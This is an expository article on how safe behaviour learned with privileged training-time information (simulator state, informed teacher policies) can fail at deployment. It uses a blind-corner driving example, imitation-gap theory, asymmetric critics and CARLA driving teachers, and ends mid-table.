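# Safe behaviour that depends on information missing at deployment

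## When does a safe behaviour depend on information that deployment will not supply?

Developers train and test many automated systems with more information than the systems will have in use. A simulator contains the exact position of every object in it, and a hospital's old records contain decisions that doctors made after the patient arrived. A system can come to depend on such information to behave safely, pass its tests, and then behave dangerously when the information is missing. Researchers have described this problem in driverless cars, robots, medical prediction and language models, often under different names.

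Suppose a driving program is trained in a simulator that gives it a list of all nearby vehicles, including any hidden behind walls. At a junction where a wall blocks the view to the right, the program learns over thousands of practice runs to brake when the list includes a car behind the wall and to keep its speed when it doesn't. It never crashes or brakes unnecessarily. A more careful program that slowed at every blind corner would finish its routes later and might well score worse. On a real road, the list can contain only what the car's own cameras and laser scanners detect. If the wall hides another car, the list omits it, and the program drives into the junction at full speed. The program is still doing what it learned to do, but its braking depended on information that a real car's sensors cannot supply.

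### The terms

A *policy* is the rule, usually a trained network, that turns what a system observes into what it does. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a course on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good results), defines a *state* as a complete description of the world and an *observation* as a partial one. At the corner, the state includes the car behind the wall, but the camera image does not. The *deployment observation* is everything the system can read when it must act in real use, including its own memory. So if the car drove behind the wall in view of the camera two seconds ago, and the policy keeps its recent images, the deployment observation contains evidence of that car.

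*Privileged information* is information that is available during training or testing but missing from what the system observes in deployment. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap from the Information Bottleneck Perspective* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines it for robots as hidden state that a simulator can supply but the real environment cannot, such as friction, the length of the robot's legs and the height of the surrounding ground. The idea goes back to the statistician Vladimir Vapnik. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with a program that must classify biopsy images as cancerous or healthy. During training, the program can also use an oncologist's report on each image, but it has no such reports once it is in use.

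Whether a piece of information is privileged depends on the task. Data scientists call it *leakage* when a model under development receives information that would be unavailable for the real prediction. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) defines leakage by the time of the prediction, the target population and the intended use. For example, a program that runs in the evening can properly use a blood result from noon, but the same result would be leakage if the program ran at breakfast.

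In driving and robotics, the extra information often enters through a policy called the *teacher*. A second policy, the *student*, learns to copy the teacher's actions from its own observations. NVIDIA's robotics course page *Leveraging Privileged Information* describes the usual steps, which are to train a teacher that has the privileged information, train a student without it to imitate the teacher, and then put the student on the robot.

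An *open-loop test* compares a model's outputs with recorded actions while the model controls nothing. In a *closed-loop test*, the model's own actions determine what it observes next. Open-loop scores therefore describe a policy in situations that an expert driver got into, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out, while closed-loop scores describe it in situations its own actions produced. At the blind corner, an open-loop test can record that the program failed to brake where the human braked, but the failure cannot cause a collision. Closed-loop testing is more faithful, though Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) note in *Comfortably Stuck* that safety concerns confine it to simulation. This is a problem because simulation is also where privileged signals are most plentiful.

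### When the missing information matters

Much privileged information can be missing at deployment without harm. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) gives a condition under which a student can match its teacher exactly. Once the student's observation is fixed, further variation in the teacher's observation must not change the teacher's action. In symbols, $a^T \perp o^T \mid o^S$, where $a^T$ is the teacher's action and $o^T$ and $o^S$ are the teacher's and student's observations. The condition fails when two states give the student the same observation but the teacher acts differently in them. For example, the student sees the same image at the junction whether or not there is a car behind the wall, but the teacher brakes only when the car is there.

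Memory can make up for some of the missing information. In the analysis by He and colleagues, the unavoidable loss in performance from lacking a privileged quantity is small if the history of past observations and actions nearly determines that quantity, or if knowing it adds nothing useful to that history. A walking robot cannot measure friction directly, but it can infer something about it from its joint readings after a foot slips. Past camera images, however, cannot reveal a car that has been behind the wall the whole time.

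Even then, slowing down at every such corner until the view opens would be safe, but the informed program never needed to learn this. The danger therefore arises when the safe action changes with a signal, the deployment observation has no substitute for that signal, and the policy has not learned a cautious default.

### Direct, inherited and encoded dependencies

A safe behaviour has a *hidden dependency* when it relies on privileged information and that reliance is neither documented nor visible in ordinary scores. Hidden dependencies can take three forms, and the same example of a corner can illustrate all three.

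In a *direct* dependency, the policy reads the signal itself, as the program with the vehicle list does. Such a dependency would often stop a release immediately, because, as *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) notes, a model cannot be used if its crucial inputs will be absent. The vehicle list does not stop the release because the real car also has a list of nearby vehicles, in the same format but with different contents. *Pictura* (2026) measured the effect in a simulator, where a policy with privileged data kept reacting to fully hidden road users and a camera-based policy did not.

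An *inherited* dependency arises when the policy never reads the signal but learns by copying a teacher that did. Suppose the student has only camera images and learns from recordings of the informed program's driving. The same wall appears repeatedly, sometimes with the teacher braking and sometimes with it holding a steady speed, and nothing in the images distinguishes the two cases. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) explained that the student then learns the teacher's policy averaged over the information that only the teacher had. If most corners are empty, that average is close to full speed. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) lists an expert driver's reactions to hidden road users among the reasons student drivers perform worse than their experts in simulation.

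In an *encoded* dependency, the signal leaks into the ordinary inputs, but only during training. Suppose the designers delete the vehicle list and let the policy learn from simulated camera images by trial and error. Unknown to them, the graphics software darkens the picture slightly for each additional vehicle it processes, even one behind the wall. The policy learns to brake when the picture darkens. A check of which inputs the policy receives would not reveal this dependency, because the camera is the only one. The darkening is a *simulator artifact*, a feature of simulated data that the real world lacks. It is also a *shortcut*, a clue that predicts the right answer in training without being the reason it is right. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes a real case, in which a steering network exploited image distortions produced by the test software.

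The form of the dependency determines where the failure can first appear. A student with an inherited dependency lacks the list in the simulator as well as on the road, so a closed-loop simulation that passes enough occupied corners should produce the crash. With a direct or an encoded dependency, the simulator keeps supplying the signal, so it can run for years without a crash unless someone removes the signal.

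### Why the dependency stays silent

Part of the explanation is how teams document their data. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues observed that compilers and similar tools can identify dependencies between pieces of code, but tools that do the same for data are far less common. One of their example configuration notes records that an input is not available in production, so substitutes must be used. A team that has written such a note knows about the problem, but the team in the blind-corner example has written only "nearby vehicles", which is accurate but gives no warning.

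The dependency doesn't show up in standard evaluation scores either, because the test cases come from the same source as the training data and so contain the same signals. An inherited dependency does cause failures in simulation, but an average can hide them. If a car waits behind one corner in two hundred, a student that fails every time still handles 99.5 per cent of corners. The test equipment may even do some of the driving. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that the default controller in Bench2Drive, a widely used simulated driving test, sometimes replaced a model's steering with its own. With this override switched off, one model's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while another's hardly changed.

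With a hidden dependency, every component works as its makers intended. A broken sensor, by contrast, deprives the vehicle of information that it previously had and that its design relied on, and a self-check can often detect the loss. The car industry already makes roughly this distinction. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers hazards from insufficient specification or performance, while a separate series of standards, ISO 26262, covers faults. A hidden dependency in a car would seem to belong under the 2022 standard.

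Losing one signal differs from a general change of conditions, such as snow or a move to another city, which alters many things at once. At the blind corner, the wall, the weather and the other car can all stay the same, and the behaviour still fails because one signal is missing. A tester can therefore look for the cause with a *paired test*, two runs that differ only in that signal.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two cases that affect how widely such a finding applies. In the first, the clue holds information that the legitimate inputs lack, as did the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious skin lesions in one set of training images. The best-scoring model must then use the clue, and one would expect every copy trained in the same way to share the defect. In the second, which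 the paper calls *underspecification*, the training data leave several solutions equally good, and copies that differ only in their random starting values can behave quite differently in use. The vehicle list is an example of the first case, while the darkened picture could be either. If a hidden car sometimes also casts a visible shadow on the road, one training run may produce a model that relies on the shadow and the next a model that relies on the darkening. A clean result for one copy would then be little evidence about the other.

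Finally, a dependency is not hidden if engineers know about it and plan for it. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), which trains a robot to find its footing over obstacles, acknowledges that a better-informed teacher would learn faster and perform better. But it restricts the part of the teacher that chooses actions to quantities the student could infer for itself. Similarly, a vehicle's dependency on a remote operator is not hidden if its designers have decided what the vehicle does when the connection drops.

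### Why developers supply the information anyway

Developers train with information that deployment will not supply mostly because learning without it is slow. Lopez-Paz and colleagues argue that a learned classifier's error shrinks with the number of examples $n$ at a rate of about $n^{-1/2}$ on hard problems and about $n^{-1}$ on easy ones. A good teacher can move the student from the slow rate towards the fast one, at which a thousand examples may achieve what would otherwise take a million. These are bounds under favourable assumptions, and no robotics team should expect a thousandfold saving, but they show why training with the extra information is attractive.

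There is a more practical reason to use a teacher with extra information when the policy works from images. Without a teacher, the policy has to learn to interpret the images and choose good actions at the same time. A teacher that is given positions directly only has to learn how to act, and the student then has a clear target to copy. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, cite controlled experiments in which this approach converged faster and more stably than reinforcement learning without the extra information. They also list a known failure: the method doesn't encourage the student to act purely to gain information, such as by edging forward at a blind corner. *When Should We Prefer State-to-Visual DAgger Over Visual Reinforcement Learning?* (2024) found that the method consistently saved computing time, largely because the teacher's stage skips rendering images,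 but did not reliably reduce the number of practice steps.

Training can also use privileged information without giving it to the policy. Many methods train two networks, an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward and is used only during training. In NVIDIA's example of a robot learning to grasp a cube from images, the critic may receive the cube's true position while the actor receives only the image. According to *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025), giving the critic this extra information removes errors that come from confusing situations that look alike to the policy. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) showed in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* that a critic can use any privileged signal that depends on the state without biasing the estimates used to train the actor.

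At the blind corner, an actor trained in this way would see the same image on some runs that end in a crash and on others that don't. If crashes are penalised heavily enough, it should learn to slow down every time. It could still learn to brake when it sees the darkened picture, because its own camera supplies that clue.

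## Why can copying a better-informed teacher make a student unsafe?

A student policy can copy its teacher as accurately as its own observations allow and still crash. Training by copying adjusts the student to reduce the difference between its action and the teacher's at each recorded moment. It penalizes this difference but doesn't penalize any collision that follows. This hardly matters if both policies have the same information, because agreeing with a safe teacher is safe. But a student that lacks some of the teacher's information can't agree with it everywhere, and the loss (the formula that scores each disagreement) determines what the student does instead.

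### The best available copy

Write $o$ for the student's observation, $s$ for the full state, including any car behind the wall, and $a$ for the teacher's action. Suppose first that the action is a number, such as a speed, and that training penalises the squared difference between the teacher's speed and the student's speed $b$. For any one observation, the average penalty splits into two parts:

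$$E[(a-b)^2 \mid o] = \mathrm{Var}(a \mid o) + (E[a \mid o]-b)^2$$

The student controls only the second part, which it makes zero by choosing $b = E[a \mid o]$, the teacher's average speed over all the states that look like $o$. If the teacher passes empty corners at 50 km/h and occupied ones at 10 km/h, and one corner in ten is occupied, the average is 46 km/h, a speed the teacher never uses. Averaging can be worse for steering. If a teacher passes an obstacle on the left or the right depending on traffic that only it can detect, its average steering may be straight ahead, towards the obstacle.

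For a choice between separate actions, such as slowing or holding speed, training usually uses log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gave to the teacher's action. The best copy is then a mixture of the teacher's actions, weighted by how probable each state is given the observation:

$$\pi_S(a \mid o) = \sum_s P(s \mid o)\,\pi_T(a \mid s)$$

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* proves this averaging result and calls the difference between the teacher and the best copy the *imitation gap*. The weights $P(s \mid o)$ are frequencies in the training data, so if a simulator puts a car behind every second wall, the student will learn to slow down half the time, however often cars are behind walls on real roads.

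### The blind corner in numbers

Suppose one corner in ten has a hidden car, and the penalty is 100 for a crash and 1 for slowing down. Slowing down always prevents a crash, and holding speed at a corner with a hidden car always causes one.

| Policy | Chance of slowing at an empty corner | Chance of slowing at an occupied corner | Expected cost per corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher with the vehicle list | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
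| Best copy under log loss | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.1 |
| Copy that always takes its likeliest action | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Policy that always slows | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The best copy slows at one corner in ten, as often as the teacher does, but at random. It therefore meets a hidden car at full speed with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which adds 9 to its expected penalty, and its occasional slowing adds another 0.1. Engineers often remove the randomness at deployment by always taking the most likely action. Here that action is to hold speed at every corner, which raises the expected penalty from 9.1 to 10. Any policy without the vehicle list that slows with probability $q$ has an expected penalty of $10 - 9q$, so the best one slows every time.

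The training loss doesn't include the penalty for a crash, so the copy would still slow at one corner in ten if that penalty were a million instead of 100. A team that picked the student with the best imitation score would also reject a safe student in favour of the dangerous copy. A student that slowed 99 times in 100 would have an average penalty of only 1.09 per corner, but its average log loss would be about 4.15, compared with 0.33 for the copy.

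More recordings don't help, because they only bring the student's estimate of the teacher's slowing rate closer to 0.1. The estimate is typically off by about 0.03 after 100 passes through the corner, and by about 0.0003 after a million. A larger network doesn't help either, since no function of $o$ can do better than the mixture.

Researchers have found the same limit in language models. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model learns from a version of itself that also has the reference answer. Researchers started a 1.7-billion-parameter student and its teacher from partial solutions that had gone wrong. The teacher recovered a correct answer in 77 per cent of cases and the student in 37 per cent. With an unrelated reference, the teacher's rate was 32 per cent, so its advantage came from the content of the reference answer. The paper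 proves that the best student matches the teacher averaged over the possible references, and that updating the student alone can't remove the remaining loss.

*Look Before You LEAP* (2026) shows that a student can lack information that is technically in its inputs. The teacher receives an enlarged crop of an image and the student receives the whole image, so the teacher has no extra pixels. But the student's internal encoding of the whole image can blur detail that is clear in the crop, and if that encoding is fixed, fitting the teacher's outputs better can't restore the detail. The student could call a tool to get a closer view, but the teacher already has that view and so never demonstrates the call. In the paper's experiments with a small model, distillation (training the student on the teacher's outputs) reduced the student's tool calls.

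### When the gap closes

For a teacher that doesn't act at random, the irreducible part of the squared error, $\mathrm{Var}(a \mid o)$, is zero only if the teacher takes the same action in every state that looks like $o$. For log loss, the irreducible part is the information that the hidden state carries about the teacher's action beyond what $o$ carries. It is zero exactly when the action is independent of the hidden state once $o$ is known, which is the condition Mammadov and colleagues state. At the corner, this condition holds if either the teacher slows whether or not the car is there, or the student's observation reveals the car.

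Nearly meeting the condition doesn't rule out a large loss of reward. Mammadov and colleagues cite a bound on the reward a student can lose over a long run, $\frac{2\sqrt{2}\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ measures the average mismatch between the two policies, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in one step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a mismatch of one in a million, the bound still allows a loss of about 28 times the largest single reward, though actual losses may be far smaller.

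A student that remembers past observations can make its behaviour depend on the hidden quantity if those observations reveal it. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks in which a hidden *context* is drawn at the start of each episode and then stays fixed, like the grip of a road surface over one drive. The student can eventually perform as well as the teacher, on average over time, if the history identifies the context and the student can recover from the mistakes it makes before then.

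The blind corner meets neither condition. Each new corner has its own hidden car or none, so what the student saw at earlier corners doesn't help it tell whether this one hides a car. Swamy and colleagues exclude such cases, citing earlier results that history can't help when the context keeps changing and each value lasts only one step. The car also can't recover from a crash. Their measure of success averages over an ever longer episode, so a few early errors have no effect on the result. That is reasonable for a robot that stumbles on its first steps, but it would be a poor standard for a car.

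Song and colleagues found that the randomness of the hidden part of the world also determines whether copying an informed expert works better than plain reinforcement learning without privileged information.

### When memory makes the copy worse

Memory adds another hazard, because a student's history includes its own actions. In recordings of the teacher approaching the corner, holding speed for the first second is strong evidence that no car is there, since the teacher would otherwise have slowed. A student with memory can learn this pattern. In use, it holds its speed for the first second in nine cases out of ten, only because the teacher usually did, and then treats its own steady speed as proof that the corner is empty. It should still assign a probability of 0.1 to a hidden car, but the recordings imply a probability of zero.

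*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this error *self-delusion* and illustrates it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. Because the opened box always held the prize in its training data, the model then predicts with certainty that the box it picked does too, when the correct probability is one half.

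The error sits in a single term of the calculation. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ the observation that follows. The model should compare

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a) \qquad \text{with} \qquad P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The first formula is right for someone watching the expert, because the expert's choice of action carries information about $\theta$. A model that chose the action itself should use the second. The notation $do(a)$ marks an *intervention*, an action that came from outside the process that produced the data, so the term $P(a \mid \theta)$ drops out. The model may still learn from what happens after its action.

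Ortega and colleagues tested both formulas on a game with five levers, one of which paid out more often than the others. The expert whom the model imitated chose the best lever 60 per cent of the time. The paper shows three runs of twenty rounds for each formula. With the first formula, two of the three runs settled on a wrong lever. With the second, all three ended up mostly choosing the best one. Three runs prove little on their own, but Swamy and colleagues tested a similar game far more widely, running 100 trials of 2,000 rounds at each of many settings. At some settings, the student trained only on recordings picked a lever at random and repeated it for ever, so it had a one in five chance of being right. A small change in how noisy the feedback was could switch the student from success to this failure, which makes the failure hard to predict.

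Swamy and colleagues found a related effect in a simulated running robot. The teacher knew the target speed, while the student received only a signal of whether it was above or below the target. When trained only on recordings, a student given its last five time steps performed worse than one given no history. They also cite earlier reports of the same repetition in steering, braking and acceleration.

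### Why labels on the student's own path do not close the gap

The standard remedy for repeated or compounding errors is *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation. The student first trains on recordings of the teacher. The student then acts, and the teacher labels each situation it reaches with the action the teacher would have taken. The student retrains on the old data plus these labels, and the cycle repeats. The student learns from situations that its own mistakes produced, which recordings of a competent teacher seldom contain.

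This removes the self-delusion, because the earlier actions in the new data are the student's own and carry no information about the hidden car. In the lever game, Swamy and colleagues found that a student trained on its own path matched the expert at every setting where the feedback carried any information. Ortega and colleagues argue that such labels are necessary once a hidden variable influences the expert, and that without them the bias remains no matter how expressive the model or how large the data set.

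But DAgger's labels still come from the informed teacher. If the student drives to the blind corner a thousand times and the teacher labels each approach, about 100 labels will be "slow" and about 900 will be "hold speed", though the images are the same. The student that best fits these labels again slows with probability 0.1, and its cost is again 9.1. Swamy and colleagues' guarantee for DAgger has the same limit, because it bounds the student's long-run shortfall by the error that remains after a long history, and at a blind corner that error never goes away.

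It would help if the teacher returned the expected cost of every action instead of naming one action. The student could then average the costs and choose slowing, at 1, over holding speed, at 10. Swamy and colleagues cite a proof that interactive imitation over histories can converge to a policy called QMDP, which chooses in roughly this way. However, QMDP assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after the next action, so it ignores the value of the information an action reveals. A car following QMDP can slow at a corner, but it would not edge forward just to see more.

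*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion through theory. It shows that copying an expert who sees the full state can fail when the expert acts very differently in states the student can't tell apart. It also proves that this kind of copying is efficient under a *deterministic filter condition*, which holds roughly when the student's history is enough to determine the state.

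### Two ways to learn what the teacher never shows

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* illustrates the problem with a row of doors. Opening the first requires a long code and earns a reward of 1. The other doors need no code. One of them earns 2 and the rest lose 2, but only the teacher has information on which one earns 2. The teacher always opens that door and never enters the code, so a student that copies it picks at random among the doors that need no code. With four doors, this student loses two thirds of a point on average, while a student that had learned the code would gain 1.

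The paper's method, ADVISOR, adjusts how much the student copies the teacher at each moment. It trains an auxiliary policy purely by imitation, using the student's observations, to estimate how well the teacher can be copied. The distance $d$ between the teacher's choice and the auxiliary policy's determines a weight $w = e^{-\alpha d}$, where the designers choose $\alpha$. The student's loss gives weight $w$ to copying and $1-w$ to reinforcement learning. The student therefore mostly copies where the auxiliary policy reproduces the teacher, and learns mostly by trial and error elsewhere.

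This is a large but incomplete improvement at the blind corner. The auxiliary policy gives probability 0.9 to holding speed and 0.1 to slowing. With $\alpha = 1$ and the distance measure used in the paper's experiments, the weight on copying is 0.9 when the corner is empty and 0.1 when it is occupied. Under the costs above and a simple form of reinforcement learning, the student learns to slow about 91 per cent of the time, for an expected cost of about 1.8. If the hidden car appears at only one corner in fifty, slowing every time is still best, but the student slows only about half the time, because the teacher looks easy to copy on the many empty runs. A larger $\alpha$ would reduce the problem, as would another measure mentioned in the paper, which takes the largest distance over all states that look alike to the student.

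The paper compared 15 training methods on 13 simulated tasks, most of them navigation. On the doors task, ADVISOR reached the full reward of 1, while reinforcement learning alone scored 0 and imitation alone (including DAgger) scored −0.59. Its advantage was less consistent on standard tasks. When an agent had to reach given coordinates in a realistic indoor simulator, ADVISOR succeeded in 88.2 per cent of trials, against 79.0 for reinforcement learning and 76.7 for imitation. But when the agent had to find a named type of object, reinforcement learning alone did slightly better, succeeding in 31.6 per cent of trials against 29.9 for ADVISOR.

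The doors task and some others were built to contain an imitation gap, so the most dramatic results come from cases chosen to suit the method. A separate experiment measured the effect of the gap by varying how far the teacher and the student could see on a grid. Students learned nearly optimal behaviour from teachers who could see as far as they could, but did much worse when the teacher could see even slightly farther. The widest gaps did not always give the worst results.

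ADVISOR needs a reward signal during training. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) addresses the case in which there are only demonstrations and a simulator without rewards. In its example, one door hides gold, with a reward of 10, and another hides a tiger, with a reward of −100. The expert has been told where the gold is, so it goes straight there and never listens at the doors, which would reduce its reward by 1. An agent that naively copies the expert opens a door at random and earns $-45\gamma$ on average. An agent that listens first earns $10\gamma - 1$, if listening always gives the right answer. With $\gamma$ close to 1, these rewards are about −45 and 9.

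Their method has three stages:

1. It infers from the demonstrations which rewards the expert was probably pursuing, while allowing for the hidden fact that guided each demonstration.
2. It adds a *prior*, a starting assumption from the designers, about how costly it is to explore in places the expert never went.
3. It trains a policy in the simulator to do as well as possible on average given its uncertainty, so that the policy explores when the likely benefit exceeds the assumed cost.

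The second stage can't be learned from the data, because no demonstration shows whether listening is safe or carries only a small penalty. In the tiger problem, when the designers rated listening too low, the agent listened less and found the gold less often. When they rated it as highly as the gold, the agent listened forever. The method also worked in a small maze with image observations, where a policy trained without the prior chose its first door at random. But the experiments gave the method the exact formula for inferring the hidden fact and a list of the places where exploring was allowed. For a real junction, someone would have to supply both, and supplying the list would mean telling the car in advance that it may edge forward to look.

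Other researchers change the teacher instead. Mammadov and colleagues' method, RAIL, restricts the teacher to information the student can recover, and Student-Informed Teacher Training penalises the teacher for actions the student can't match.

### Using the extra information only to score actions

A student that copies its teacher learns the average of the teacher's actions. A privileged critic avoids this by scoring the student's own actions, which it does only during training. It can give holding speed a penalty of 100 when the hidden car is there and 0 when it isn't. The average penalty for holding speed is then 10, compared with 1 for slowing, so the student learns to slow.

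This works only if the critic also has the student's history. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) analysed a common version in which the critic sees only the current state. The state determines how the world will change next, but the student's next action depends on what the student remembers. Suppose a car drives behind the wall on two runs, and the student's camera catches it only on the first. The state is now the same on both runs, but the student may slow on the first and not on the second. A critic that sees only the state has to give both runs the same value.

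Formally, let $V(h)$ be the expected future reward after history $h$. Baisero and Amato prove that a value based on the state alone generally has no consistent definition when the policy uses memory, and that even where it has one, it is generally a biased estimate of $V(h)$. The bias disappears if the policy reacts only to its current observation and that observation reveals the whole state, but then the student has lost nothing. They point out that earlier robot experiments with state-only critics used images with a clear view of the whole workspace. Giving the critic both history and state removes the bias in every case:

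$$V(h) = E[V(h,s) \mid h]$$

Their experiments covered eight navigation tasks with 20 runs of each method. In two of the tasks, the agent had to choose a path at a fork and could learn the right one only by first visiting a priest elsewhere on the map. The state-only critic gave an agent at the fork the same value whether or not it had made the visit, and its students failed. Only the critic with both history and state produced students that solved these two tasks. The state-only critic was competitive in one of the eight tasks. In the others, its students failed, learned inferior behaviour or, in one case, learned the task and then unlearned it.

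There is less agreement on why the state helps. Baisero and Amato argue that it can't make the critic's scores more informative on average, because $V(h)$ is already the right quantity for training the policy. They conjecture that the state acts as a convenient summary of a long history, and that in theory any state drawn at random from those compatible with the history would work equally well. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* attributes the errors that a privileged critic avoids to the policy's limited memory, which can be identical after two histories that call for different estimates of the hidden state. An ordinary critic's error grows with the difference between those estimates. The extra information can also increase a different error, because the privileged scores may be harder to fit with a policy that lacks the state. The proof assumes linear critics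 and a fixed rule for updating memory, so it explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee better results for large networks.

Ebi and colleagues propose choosing which signals to give the critic by using a statistical test of dependence before training and checking afterwards whether the signal improved the critic's predictions. On their simulated tasks, giving the critic well-chosen signals worked as well as or better than giving it the full state.

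A privileged critic can also reward the student for looking, which an informed teacher never demonstrates. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) trains robots to act in ways that improve what they can see, using a critic whose extra information can come from additional sensors. The paper proves that its training objective requires this extra information whenever the policy can't observe the full state. At the blind corner, such a critic could score edging forward highly if the student tried it during practice.

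## What did driving models learn from teachers that could see hidden hazards?

Some of the best-measured examples of the imitation gap come from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A teacher in CARLA has access to the position of every road user, including those behind walls and parked vans. For several years, researchers chose teachers based on their own driving performance. More recent work has found that a teacher can drive very well and still produce students that hit pedestrians, and that giving the teacher less information can improve the student.

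### Learning by Cheating

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Learning by Cheating*, split learning to drive from camera images into two stages. They first trained a teacher on about four hours of driving by a hand-written autopilot. The teacher received a map of the surrounding 64 metres, drawn from the simulator's records, with separate layers for the road, lane boundaries, vehicles, pedestrians and each colour of traffic light. They then trained a student that received one forward camera image, its own speed and a command such as "turn left". Both networks produced *waypoints*, a short series of positions for the car to drive through, which a simple controller turned into steering, throttle and braking. The student first copied the teacher on recorded drives and then trained further with DAgger.

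Copying a teacher that had itself copied the autopilot worked better than copying the autopilot directly because the training software could query the teacher in any situation, which it can't do with a recording. The paper attributes the improvement to separating learning to act from learning to see, but its experiments suggest that the separation alone achieved little. In a town and weather that the student hadn't trained on, direct copying reached the destination on 20 per cent of routes and plain two-stage copying on 16 per cent. Adding DAgger's labels on the student's own path raised the figure to 64 per cent. Having the teacher instead supply an answer for every possible command at each moment, not just the command in force, raised it to 96 per cent, and combining the two methods raised it to 100 per cent.

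The benchmark behind that 100 per cent didn't count collisions as failures. On a stricter one that did, the student succeeded on 85 per cent of routes in dense traffic, against 67 per cent for the best earlier method. An update to CARLA then changed its graphics and its pedestrians' behaviour. In the new version the student's success rate was 39 per cent, but the teacher's was only 45 and the autopilot's 59, so it made sense to work on the teacher's driving.

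CARLA researchers widely adopted the method because, as Nguyen and colleagues explain, collecting human driving in a simulator is costly, while a teacher with access to the simulator's state can produce labelled drives automatically. At first, better teachers produced better students. Once the teachers scored well, most researchers treated them as fixed and worked on the students, whose scores levelled off well below their teachers'.

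### Braking for pedestrians behind parked cars

Giving a teacher hidden information is an easy way to improve it if researchers judge it only on its own driving. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) doubled the cruising speed of an earlier teacher to about 29 km/h and found that the teacher could no longer stop in time when a pedestrian ran into the road. They fixed this by slowing it to about 7 km/h whenever a pedestrian was within 30 metres ahead. As they describe it, the rule applies even when the pedestrian isn't visible to the camera.

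Their student averaged the teacher's choices, as theory predicts. The teacher always chose one of four target speeds (0, 7, 18 or 29 km/h), but the student, a widely used network called TransFuser that combines camera images with laser scans, produced speeds across the whole range. When Jaeger and colleagues had the network assign a probability to each of the four speeds, driving at the likeliest speed led to 1.25 collisions with vehicles per kilometre, while driving at the probability-weighted average reduced this to 0.83. The likeliest action was also worse than the mixture in the blind-corner arithmetic. However, hidden information wasn't the only cause of the student's uncertainty, some of which concerned events that hadn't happened yet, such as a light about to turn red.

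The next influential teacher was PDM-Lite, a set of hand-written rules that can handle all 38 scenarios in a harder version of CARLA's public test. It works roughly as follows:

1. It plans a path on the simulator's map of lanes and shifts the path sideways where an obstacle blocks it.
2. It predicts where other road users will be over the next two seconds, using their exact positions and motion and assuming that they keep their current controls.
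3. It proposes a speed with a standard car-following formula and simulates its own car at that speed. If its outline would overlap another vehicle's, it sets the target speed to zero.

It also reads traffic lights and speed limits from the simulator. None of these steps depends on what a camera on the car would show.

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) found in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* that the teacher, PDM-Lite, slowed for a pedestrian about to step into its path even when a parked vehicle still hid most of the pedestrian from the camera. They adjusted the car-following formula so that the teacher braked later and more sharply, and stopped about four metres from the pedestrian, who was by then in plain view. Students trained on the new drives had about a quarter as many collisions with pedestrians. The teacher's own rate of pedestrian collisions didn't change,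 so testing the teacher would have given no reason to prefer either version.

According to the paper, later braking made the students safer, likely because a pedestrian directly in front of the car is a clear signal to learn from, whereas earlier braking required the student to guess where a pedestrian might appear. The adjustment didn't remove the problem at night. In one run, the student didn't recognise a pedestrian until the car's headlights reached them, a few frames before the collision. The teacher would have braked before the pedestrian became visible, so its recordings contained few examples of a car still moving fast towards a suddenly lit pedestrian, and the student probably never learned to brake in that situation.

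### What LEAD took away from the teacher

Nguyen and colleagues released LEAD in December 2025 and published it at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in June 2026. It consists of a modified version of the PDM-Lite teacher and the driving data that version produced, and it addresses three mismatches between teacher and student.

The first difference between teacher and student is *visibility*, because the teacher reacts to road users that the student's sensors can't detect. The second is *uncertainty*. A teacher that knows the exact speed and acceleration of an oncoming car can turn safely through a narrow gap, but a student that copies the manoeuvre has only an estimate of that speed and needs a wider margin. The third is *intent*, or knowledge of the intended route. The teacher PDM-Lite follows a path with a point every ten centimetres, while the student receives a single point some way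 ahead.

The restrictions on the teacher deal with visibility and uncertainty. The table combines the restrictions in the main paper with details from *Supplementary Material for LEAD* by Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues.

| Situation | What the restricted teacher does |
|---|---|
| Road users outside the camera's view | Ignores them, with allowance for their size, the weather and the time of day |
| Traffic lights | Considers only those in the camera's view, brakes more firmly on approach, and stops farther back at some layouts |
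| Speed limits | Uses the posted limit or the second-highest speed among nearby road users, whichever is lower |
| Junctions with a blocked view | Slows before entering |
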